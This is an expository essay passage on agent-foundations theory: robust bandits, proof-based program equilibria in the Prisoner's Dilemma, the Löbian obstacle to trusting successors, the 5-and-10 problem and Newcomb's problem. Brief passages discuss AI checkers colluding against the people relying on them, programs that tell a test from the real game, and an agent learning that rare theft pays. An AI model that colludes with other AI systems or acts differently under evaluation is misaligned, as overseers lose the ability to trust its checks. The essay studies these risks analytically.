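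Kusum's result concerns prediction and still needs the oracle. Kosoy and Pathak use partial hypotheses for decisions and do without it. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A robust bandit has a set of arms X, a set of outcomes D, a known reward function r, and a set of hypotheses H. Each hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes (a closed convex set, so it includes mixtures of its members). An adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from H and doesn't reveal it. Then, in each of T rounds:

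1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

The value of an arm under a hypothesis is its expected reward in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. V* is the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis, and the regret over T rounds is

R(T) = T × V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

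In a small example, an arm gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the agent has two hypotheses about the chance of success.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 40 to 90 percent | 50 to 60 percent | 0.5, from arm B |
| Hypothesis 2 | 70 to 90 percent | 50 to 60 percent | 0.7, from arm A |

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and T is 100, so the benchmark is 50. A learner that always plays A has an expected regret of 10 if the adversary keeps A's chance of success at 40 percent. A better learner starts with A, in case hypothesis 2 is true, and switches to B if A's success rate falls clearly below 70 percent. If the adversary keeps A's success rate at 80 percent, the learner never discovers which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to, because it already earns more than either hypothesis guarantees.

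This weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, since some hypothesis in H still has to be true. It also lowers the standard of success. If A's chance of success were 90 percent throughout, a learner that always played B would have no regret, despite collecting at most 60 on average when it could have had 90. Judging actions by their worst case also works poorly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Alice's only hypothesis leaves Bob's move in each round completely open, cooperating has a worst-case payoff of 0 and defecting has one of 1, so always defecting counts as perfect play even against tit-for-tat.

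### A narrow case that stays fast

Kosoy and Pathak's main theorem is about linear robust bandits. The arms are the points of one ball and the outcomes are the points of another, in any number of dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. A hypothesis is a set of equations

Cy + Bx + d = 0

that the average outcome y must satisfy when the learner plays x. The learner doesn't know the matrices B and C or the vector d. Wherever the equations leave y undetermined, the adversary chooses. The solutions also have to cut through the outcome ball at a definite angle and not merely graze it.

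In this case, a learner can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description. The factor hidden in this bound grows polynomially with the dimensions and the range of rewards, and also as the angle gets closer to grazing. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require regret of that order.

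The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case, giving less weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It plays that arm until the average outcome becomes too surprising, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. A simpler version, which plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds, has regret of order T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T, which reduces the regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring the other factors.

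The hard step is picking the arm. Kosoy and Pathak turn it into a quadratic optimization problem with six constraints, and a known algorithm solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints to high accuracy in polynomial time. Using balls keeps the number of constraints fixed because a single quadratic inequality describes a ball in any number of dimensions, while a cube with n dimensions needs 2n inequalities.

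Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time solution would give one for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. Kosoy and Pathak prove hardness for three changes to the linear case:

- The outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
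- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

With any of these changes, it is already NP-hard to find the best arm when the hypothesis is known. A fast learner would solve that problem too, since one could let it play against a simulated adversary and then choose at random among the arms it played. The results rule out, on the usual assumptions, even learners with much more regret than √T, as long as it grows like some fixed power of T below 1. (Without that condition, a slow learner could qualify by postponing its computation.)

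Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem, outside the linear setting, in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Each arm is a group of k nodes in a network. Each hypothesis is also such a group, and its best arm is that same group. The adversary shows the learner the same network in every round. That network is consistent with every hypothesis whose k nodes are all linked to one another, so a learner with low regret would have to find such a group, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

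The cube is the clearest example of what can happen when theorists give up two idealizations at once, here complete hypotheses and unlimited computing power. If the hypothesis is complete and gives each arm's average reward as a weighted sum of its n coordinates, each between −1 and 1, the agent can easily find the best arm by setting each coordinate to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight. With a partial hypothesis, the same search can become equivalent to dividing a network's nodes into two groups so as to cut as many links as possible. Each corner of the cube represents one way to divide the nodes, and the worst-case reward rises with the number of links cut. An agent with unlimited computing power could check every corner, but 50 nodes give about 10^15 corners, and each further node doubles the number. So planning on the cube remains possible if theorists give up only one of these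 idealizations, but in general it becomes intractable if they give up both.

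## Unlimited proof search in games between programs

Reflective oracles let two programs predict each other with the help of an imaginary device. Programs that can read each other's source code can instead look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. The theory of such programs also began with an idealizing assumption, that they could search through proofs of any length.

The standard setting is a Prisoner's Dilemma that takes place only once. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and each then cooperates or defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

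| | The other program cooperates | The other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both players defect and get 0. This changes when the programs can read each other's code, because submitting a different program may also change what the other one does. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

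The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two copies earn 2 each, and if a player replaces one copy with any other program, the remaining copy defects and that player gets at most 0. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does if their source code differs by one blank space. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques" in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

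Whatever its opponent's code, FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate. It is therefore unexploitable as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths. Its behavior against another FairBot is much less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. In mutual defection, neither program finds a proof because none exists.

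### Löb's theorem

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Here □φ stands for the sentence of arithmetic "there is a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The implication □φ → φ means that φ is true if Peano arithmetic can prove it. According to Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this implication only for sentences φ that it can also prove. For example, if φ is the contradiction 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Löb's theorem then implies that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it can also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

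Suppose there are two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the programs' source code, Peano arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. A proof of "A and B" needs only another line or so to become a proof of A, and likewise for B. So Peano arithmetic proves that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
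3. Putting these together, it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first found that FairBots cooperate with each other, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof. Two FairBots don't both defect because each acts on finding a proof that the other cooperates, and never on finding a proof that the other defects.

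The proof of Löb's theorem explains why the programs don't get stuck reasoning about each other's reasoning forever. Instead of an endless chain of proofs about proofs, it uses one self-referring sentence Ψ, which is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then "if Ψ is provable, then φ" is provable too, and so is "Ψ is provable", which makes φ provable. Since □φ → φ, it follows that φ is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "if Ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and so φ is too.

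### Programs that have to stop

FairBot searches forever if there is no proof to find. A program that always finishes needs a proof budget k. It checks every proof of at most k characters, cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

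Small budgets make a difference. With 10 characters, DupocBot can't prove even that CooperateBot, a program whose only instruction is to cooperate, will cooperate. A billion characters, about 200,000 pages, should be plenty to prove a fact this simple.

Two DupocBots look unable to cooperate at any budget, though. The first needs a proof that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, and such a chain shouldn't fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 percent guessed that the search would run out of budget and the programs would defect.

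Barasz and colleagues had asserted the opposite in 2014. They wrote that bounded versions of Löb's theorem were well known among logicians and that "with the right parameters" all their theorems would hold for programs with finite budgets. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls being a little suspicious of such claims. He had never seen a satisfactory proof, and he thought one might be hard to write up because the claims were false. Earlier results on bounded proofs by the logician Pavel Pudlák didn't quite apply, because the statements these programs try to prove often mention the length of the proofs themselves.

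Critch (2016) supplied the missing theorem. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let φ[k] be a statement about the number k. In the form needed here, the parametric bounded Löb theorem is as follows:

If the proof system proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters for every k above k₂.

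Let φ[k] be the sentence "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". If φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes φ[k] true. The proof system can prove this implication, so the condition holds, and two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough.

The proof fits into the budget because it applies one general proof, which covers all large values of k, instead of following the two searches step by step. Suppose the general proof has a million characters. To apply it to its own budget, a program adds a few lines containing the number k, which has only 24 binary digits if k is ten million. The general proof stays the same length as k grows, and the added lines grow only with the logarithm of k, so the total is less than k once k is large enough.

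The result is fairly robust. Critch also proved that two such programs with different budgets cooperate if both budgets exceed some threshold, with a small allowance for the length of the opponent's code. DupocBot also cooperates with any program that reliably cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues add a probabilistic version, in which each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. Both then cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 percent when q is 95 percent. So the surprising cooperation of FairBots did not depend on unlimited proof search.

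The surviving result is asymptotic, and its threshold is unknown. Levine's list of open problems includes how large k must be. He suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, then tabulating the smallest budget at which the programs cooperate. He also asks whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions.

A finite search can also take far too long to run. If proofs use 100 different characters, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters to check. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two programs that both tried the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. That seems right, but the designers then have to anticipate what sort of program theirs will meet. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that a faster search leaves less room for the two programs to differ.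 In 2022 they conjectured that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

### A machine-checked version

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues published a version in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. It has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. To trust the results, a reader needs to examine only ten definitions, since Lean checks the rest. Duclaux and colleagues believe theirs is the first machine-checked treatment with proof budgets. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an abstract from the machine learning conference ICML, also describes a Lean formalization with nine programs as a first.

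About 96,000 of the lines replace an assumption with a theorem. The bounded Löb argument requires that a proof system can verify its own proofs efficiently. Critch and colleagues had assumed that verifying a proof of ℓ characters inside the system takes a proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues prove only a polynomial bound of degree 16 for their own system. This is enough because the argument only involves verifying proofs that are tiny compared with k. Duclaux and colleagues don't calculate the threshold for cooperation either.

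They also settled a match between DupocBot and CupodBot that Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with large k defect against each other, by the same theorem with the actions exchanged, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate. They wanted to argue from symmetry, but noticed that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker.

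Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a suitable proof system. Its only axiom about the two actions is that one of them is the number 0 and the other is the number 1, without specifying which. The argument then has four steps:

1. Exchanging the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of exactly the same length.
2. If both programs in a match have the actions exchanged in their code, their searches therefore succeed or fail as before, and each program now takes the opposite action.
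3. Exchanging the actions turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The new match is the old one with the players' seats reversed, which is possible only if the two programs take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot must be the one that defects.

DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot loses 1. This holds for every budget, whereas the cooperation of two DupocBots holds only for large ones. The result depends on a proof system that treats the two actions alike, so the conjecture may still be open for other systems.

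The same tools refuted an example that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. They stated that their program DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and otherwise it cooperates. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true if DIMCID defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead to a proof of its condition for defecting, which would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID with a large enough budget defects against every program, even CooperateBot, which never defects. The error is a little surprising, because Critch had already reported that another program, IndignationBot, defects against every program for a similar reason.

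### Proving that a search fails

Some of the theorems about unlimited search have not carried over. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could safely earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. Critch and colleagues think programs like PrudentBot could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive there.

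FairBot passes the second test, but PrudentBot can't prove this in Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot in effect has to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run its second search in PA+1, a stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and still defects against CooperateBot.

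When every program has the same budget k, the corresponding problem is to prove, within k symbols, that another search of budget k fails. Some failed searches have no such proof. One example is a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. Its search therefore fails, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its consequences within the same budget, this program would find a proof that it defects, which is a contradiction.

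For other searches the answer depends on what Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". A consistent system can prove Con(n) for any particular n, since there are only finitely many proofs to check, but the proof could be very long. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n symbols are enough. In most of these matches, a program that could prove in k symbols that a search of budget k fails could extend that proof by a few lines to prove Con(n), with n and the proof's length both close to k.

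This affects some very simple programs. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot, then defects if the opponent cooperated and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its budget, that its own search against DefectBot fails. Among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues compare, 9 of the 78 pairings depend on questions of this kind.

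They also built a PrudentBot that runs both of its searches with budget k. For large k, its results compare with those of the original as follows:

| Match | Unlimited proof search | Budget k, if the proof that a search fails fits | Budget k, if it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against FairBot or DupocBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot against its copy | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
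| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Only CooperateBot cooperates | Only CooperateBot cooperates | Only CooperateBot cooperates |

So when the same idealization is relaxed, FairBot still cooperates in the limit, but whether PrudentBot does is undecided. Duclaux and colleagues note that programs with budgets can't move to a stronger system as the original PrudentBot did, and can only use a larger budget. Perhaps a PrudentBot with a much larger budget for its second search would cooperate as before, and this may be the sort of thing Barasz and colleagues meant by the right parameters. But their paper doesn't prove it, and the results in the table are for a single shared budget.

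### Programs that see only part of each other

So far both programs have read each other's exact code, which is also an idealization. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. The distribution can range from identifying the opponent to being the same for every opponent.

They first prove when this information is useless. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither player randomizes have the same outcomes in the program game as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If two programs were cooperating, either player could substitute a look-alike that defects and raise its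 payoff from 2 to 3, because the opponent would receive the same information and go on cooperating. Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't prevent this if the program can tell a test from the real game.

Between the extremes, Duclaux and colleagues relied on computer experiments with a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and DBot. For pairings that depend on bounded consistency, their main results assume that the proof doesn't fit. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both programs cooperate always, 11/18 of the time, or never. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. Under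 the opposite assumption, that the proof fits, 959 ended that way, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

Transparency ranged from 0 to 1 and was the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removed. The programs also varied in caution. A program with caution 0.8, for example, cooperates if it assigns at least 80 percent probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. One kind of information made programs that behave alike hard to tell apart, and another did the same for programs with similar code.

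Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution 0.8 and information about behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling. If the proofs about failed searches do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

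These thresholds suggest that programs can cooperate without perfect transparency. I would not read much into the exact figures, though, because the players could only choose among eight ready-made programs. A real opponent could write a new program that looks as much like DupocBot as possible but defects, and the theorem about undetectable deviations predicts no cooperation in that situation. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, because it would be collusion against the people relying on the checks.

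### Running the opponent instead

A program can also do without proofs by running its opponent's code and copying the result. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each usually has a small probability ε of cooperating without running the other. If ε is 5 percent, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 programs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists this among the known cooperative equilibria, and the two programs need not use the same ε.

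This method needs no proof budget and raises no question about consistency, but it can be exploited. The program cooperates with DefectBot 5 percent of the time and loses 0.05 per game on average. DefectBot's player gains 0.15, compared with 2 from cooperating, so players have little incentive to defect. Levine reports that proponents find simulation more robust and less mind-bending than Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues reply that proofs can be more efficient, because a program that looks for the right proof first can skip the chain of programs reasoning about each other.

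## Certain proofs, perfect predictors and exact copies

DupocBot and the other programs in these games are exact in several ways. They always do the same thing in the same situation, many of them act only on what they can prove, and CliqueBot cooperates only with a perfect copy of itself. It is tempting to treat all this as a single assumption of exact determinism, but it combines three:

- The world follows fixed rules, so its present state determines the next one.
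- The agent reasons by certain proof and gives no weight to conclusions that are merely likely.
- Predictors are never wrong, and copies always make the same choice.

Any one of these can hold without the others. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to claims about the digits of pi, which involve no chance. A mathematician can prove theorems about dice. A forecaster can be wrong about a clockwork machine because she can't see all the gears.

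An agent's job is often easier when its environment follows fixed rules. Joint AIXI with normalization, for example, provably learns deterministic environments, but nobody has shown that it learns random ones. The difficulties below come mostly from assuming that proofs are certain and predictions are perfect.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve a goal. Fallenstein's note from a MIRI workshop that December, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, restates the rule in symbols. If G is the sentence "the goal is achieved", the agent takes action a only if its proof system S proves a → G.

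Suppose such an agent runs a dam, and G means that the town downstream never floods. The agent could hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule with the same proof system. It first needs a proof that this is safe, and the natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor will take an action b only if S proves b → G.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, the town stays dry.

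The agent can verify the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step requires S to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for each action b, and by Löb's theorem S can prove this only if it already proves b → G. The agent would therefore have to check in advance every action its successor might take. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, removes most of the reason to build a faster successor.

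An agent can still trust a successor with a weaker proof system. If S₁ is S plus axioms to the effect that whatever S proves is true, an agent using S₁ can approve one using S. But that successor can only approve agents with a still weaker system. Each handover uses up one layer of these axioms, so if the first agent starts with ten layers, none are left after ten handovers.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximizes expected utility only has to expect its successor to do at least as well as the alternatives, and doesn't need to be certain that the successor's conclusions are true.

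Garrabrant and colleagues had already proved a result of this kind about the beliefs of logical inductors. Suppose an inductor considers a sentence φ on day n and will reconsider it on a later day m. Their self-trust theorem is, roughly,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that vanishes as n grows. If the inductor learned that after more thought it would give φ a probability above 90 percent, it would give φ at least about 90 percent now. An inductor also comes to expect that no proof of any stated length, however long, will turn up a contradiction in its axioms. Its probability that the axioms are consistent outright stays below 1 forever, so it never acquires the certainty that Löb's theorem forbids.

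The self-trust theorem is asymptotic, and it concerns what an agent believes. It doesn't establish that the agent would leave its own decision-making alone. Demski and colleagues study that question for agents that use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Their main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite one of its own future choices. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

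1. Rewriting a future choice is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it, if the future self is going to make that choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action and a future choice.
3. The agent expects its future self to choose its part of that combination without being forced to.
4. So the agent loses nothing by leaving its future self alone.

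The agent only has to know how its future self will choose, not which action it will take. This meets Yudkowsky's requirement that an agent approve a successor on general grounds.

Demski and colleagues admit that their assumptions are strong. Each act of self-modification can change only one future choice. The agent must also expect no failures of coordination with itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red too, and would do better to rewrite itself. The third step of the proof is the most demanding, because the agent has to know how good its future choice will be before knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value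 of your next chess move before you have found it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that last assumption. If the agent's estimate of the future choice can be too low by up to ε, rewriting itself can look better by at most ε, so the error carries over without growing. But the agent can come to trust itself fully only if the error shrinks toward zero for all possible self-modifications at once as the agent learns.

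Nobody has yet combined this with logical induction. Updateless decision theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The decision theory also requires a probability for each belief state the agent might later have, but a sentence listing all of an inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Demski and colleagues sketch a modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this size problem, but they expect even the improved theorems they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

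Yudkowsky had challenged doubters to show how probabilistic reasoning would resolve the problem, and this work partly does so. The Löbian obstacle looks like an artifact of requiring certain proof, so the problem has eased for agents that reason in probabilities. But a designer who wants a proof that every later generation of a system will be safe still faces the obstacle, because that goal also requires certainty.

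### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent that is certain it will take a $10 bill rather than a $5 bill divides by zero when it calculates the expected value of taking the $5. Agents that reason by proof avoid this problem, but they may take the $5.

*Embedded Agency* presents a version in which the agent knows its own source code and the rules of its world, where it gets whichever bill it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".

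1. Suppose φ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is true as well, simply because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, but it mistakenly treats the second half of φ as information about what would happen if it took the $10.

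An agent that accepts whichever comparison it proves first does better in this simple world, since it is easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly gets longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the payout is still $10 but depends on a complicated calculation, the agent may well find the spurious proof first.

Fallenstein's note explains why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent avoids the problem. That agent only has to prove something about the action it takes. Suppose its goal is to get at least $7. If it proved "if I take the $5, I get at least $7", it would take the $5 and get only $5, so its proof system would have proved something false. An agent looking for the best action also has to prove things about the actions it rejects, and once it can prove that it will reject an action, it can prove anything about what would happen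 if it took that action.

Realistic agents rarely find the best action, and many of them have a fallback option that they give up only for something better. Fallenstein showed that these agents have the same problem. If the fallback is the $10, such an agent can prove that taking the $10 would pay $1, switch to the $5, and thereby make its proof correct.

In one of several proposed repairs, Vladimir Slepnev's agent "plays chicken" with its proof system by immediately taking any action it proves it won't take. A sound system therefore can't prove in advance that the agent will refuse the $10, which blocks the spurious proof. But Slepnev's model adds another idealization, an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists.

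Another repair is to keep the agent's source code out of the axioms it uses to evaluate its actions. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* pointed out that this brings back a Cartesian barrier between the decision and everything else. The repair works well for choosing between two bills, but it seems less suitable when the world contains a copy of the agent, because the agent needs its source code to work out that the copy will do the same thing.

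Adding uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces this choice can find the same spurious proof about the case it considers 95 percent likely. Demski and Garrabrant see more promise in forced exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability. An agent that takes the $5 one time in a hundred, and otherwise the $10, loses an average of 5 cents per choice but learns from experience what each bill is worth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it is about to do.

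Exploration also has a subtler problem, because an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A rare, random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as a fluke. The agent then learns that stealing is worthwhile, although no one would hire an agent that stole as a policy. Forced exploration is also dangerous where some actions, such as dropping the anvil, are irreversible.

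In this case the problem changed form. The proof-based agent relies on a true but misleading conditional, while the exploring agent may draw the wrong conclusion from actions it seldom takes. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because people take the $10 without difficulty and nobody can yet write down what those people are doing right, not because they worry that future machines will pass up money.

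### A predictor that makes mistakes

The philosopher Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem into decision theory in 1969. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent box holds $1,000. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. The argument doesn't need a perfect predictor, though people often describe it as perfect. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

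Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the prediction, so it needs probabilities that depend on the choice. As *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* explains, Leonard Savage's older framework had no place for these, and Richard Jeffrey's supplied one. If the predictor is right with probability p whatever you choose, the expected payoffs are

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

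One box is better when 2p × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, which means that p is greater than 0.5005.

| Accuracy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. The boxes are already sealed, so the closed box is full with some probability q that your choice can't affect. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every q, however accurate the predictor is. Each theory gives the same advice about a good but fallible predictor as about a perfect one, so their disagreement doesn't depend on the assumption of a perfect predictor.

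The threshold is low because the prizes are so unequal. It equals 1/2 plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the predictor is equally good at recognizing both kinds of people. If it is right about one-boxers with probability a and about two-boxers with probability b, evidential reasoning favors taking one box only when a + b is greater than 1.001. The predictor's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to determine which choice evidential reasoning favors. For example, suppose a predictor always predicts that people will take one box. If 90 percent of people do, it is right 90 percent of the time, but a is 1 and b is 0. The closed box is full for everyone, so even an evidential reasoner should take both.

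A similar threshold applies to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Demski and colleagues use to motivate updateless decision theory. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads. After tails, it pays you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. If the predictor's accuracy is p, a policy of paying is worth 50p − 5 dollars on average and a policy of refusing is worth 50 − 50p. Paying is better when p is greater than 0.55.

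### Copies that are only similar

Playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself is like facing a perfect predictor. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect, whereas a causal reasoner defects. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat an exact copy's choice as fully under the agent's control, with control dropping sharply for agents that are only similar, but they ask how this would work.

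*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gave a precise answer for one kind of similarity. Duclaux and colleagues cite its games as a case of partial transparency. Each player gets G if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets G + 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a policy that acts based on only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. The players choose their policies in the ordinary way, knowing that changing their own policy affects the number the other policy receives, so cooperation doesn't depend on evidential reasoning.

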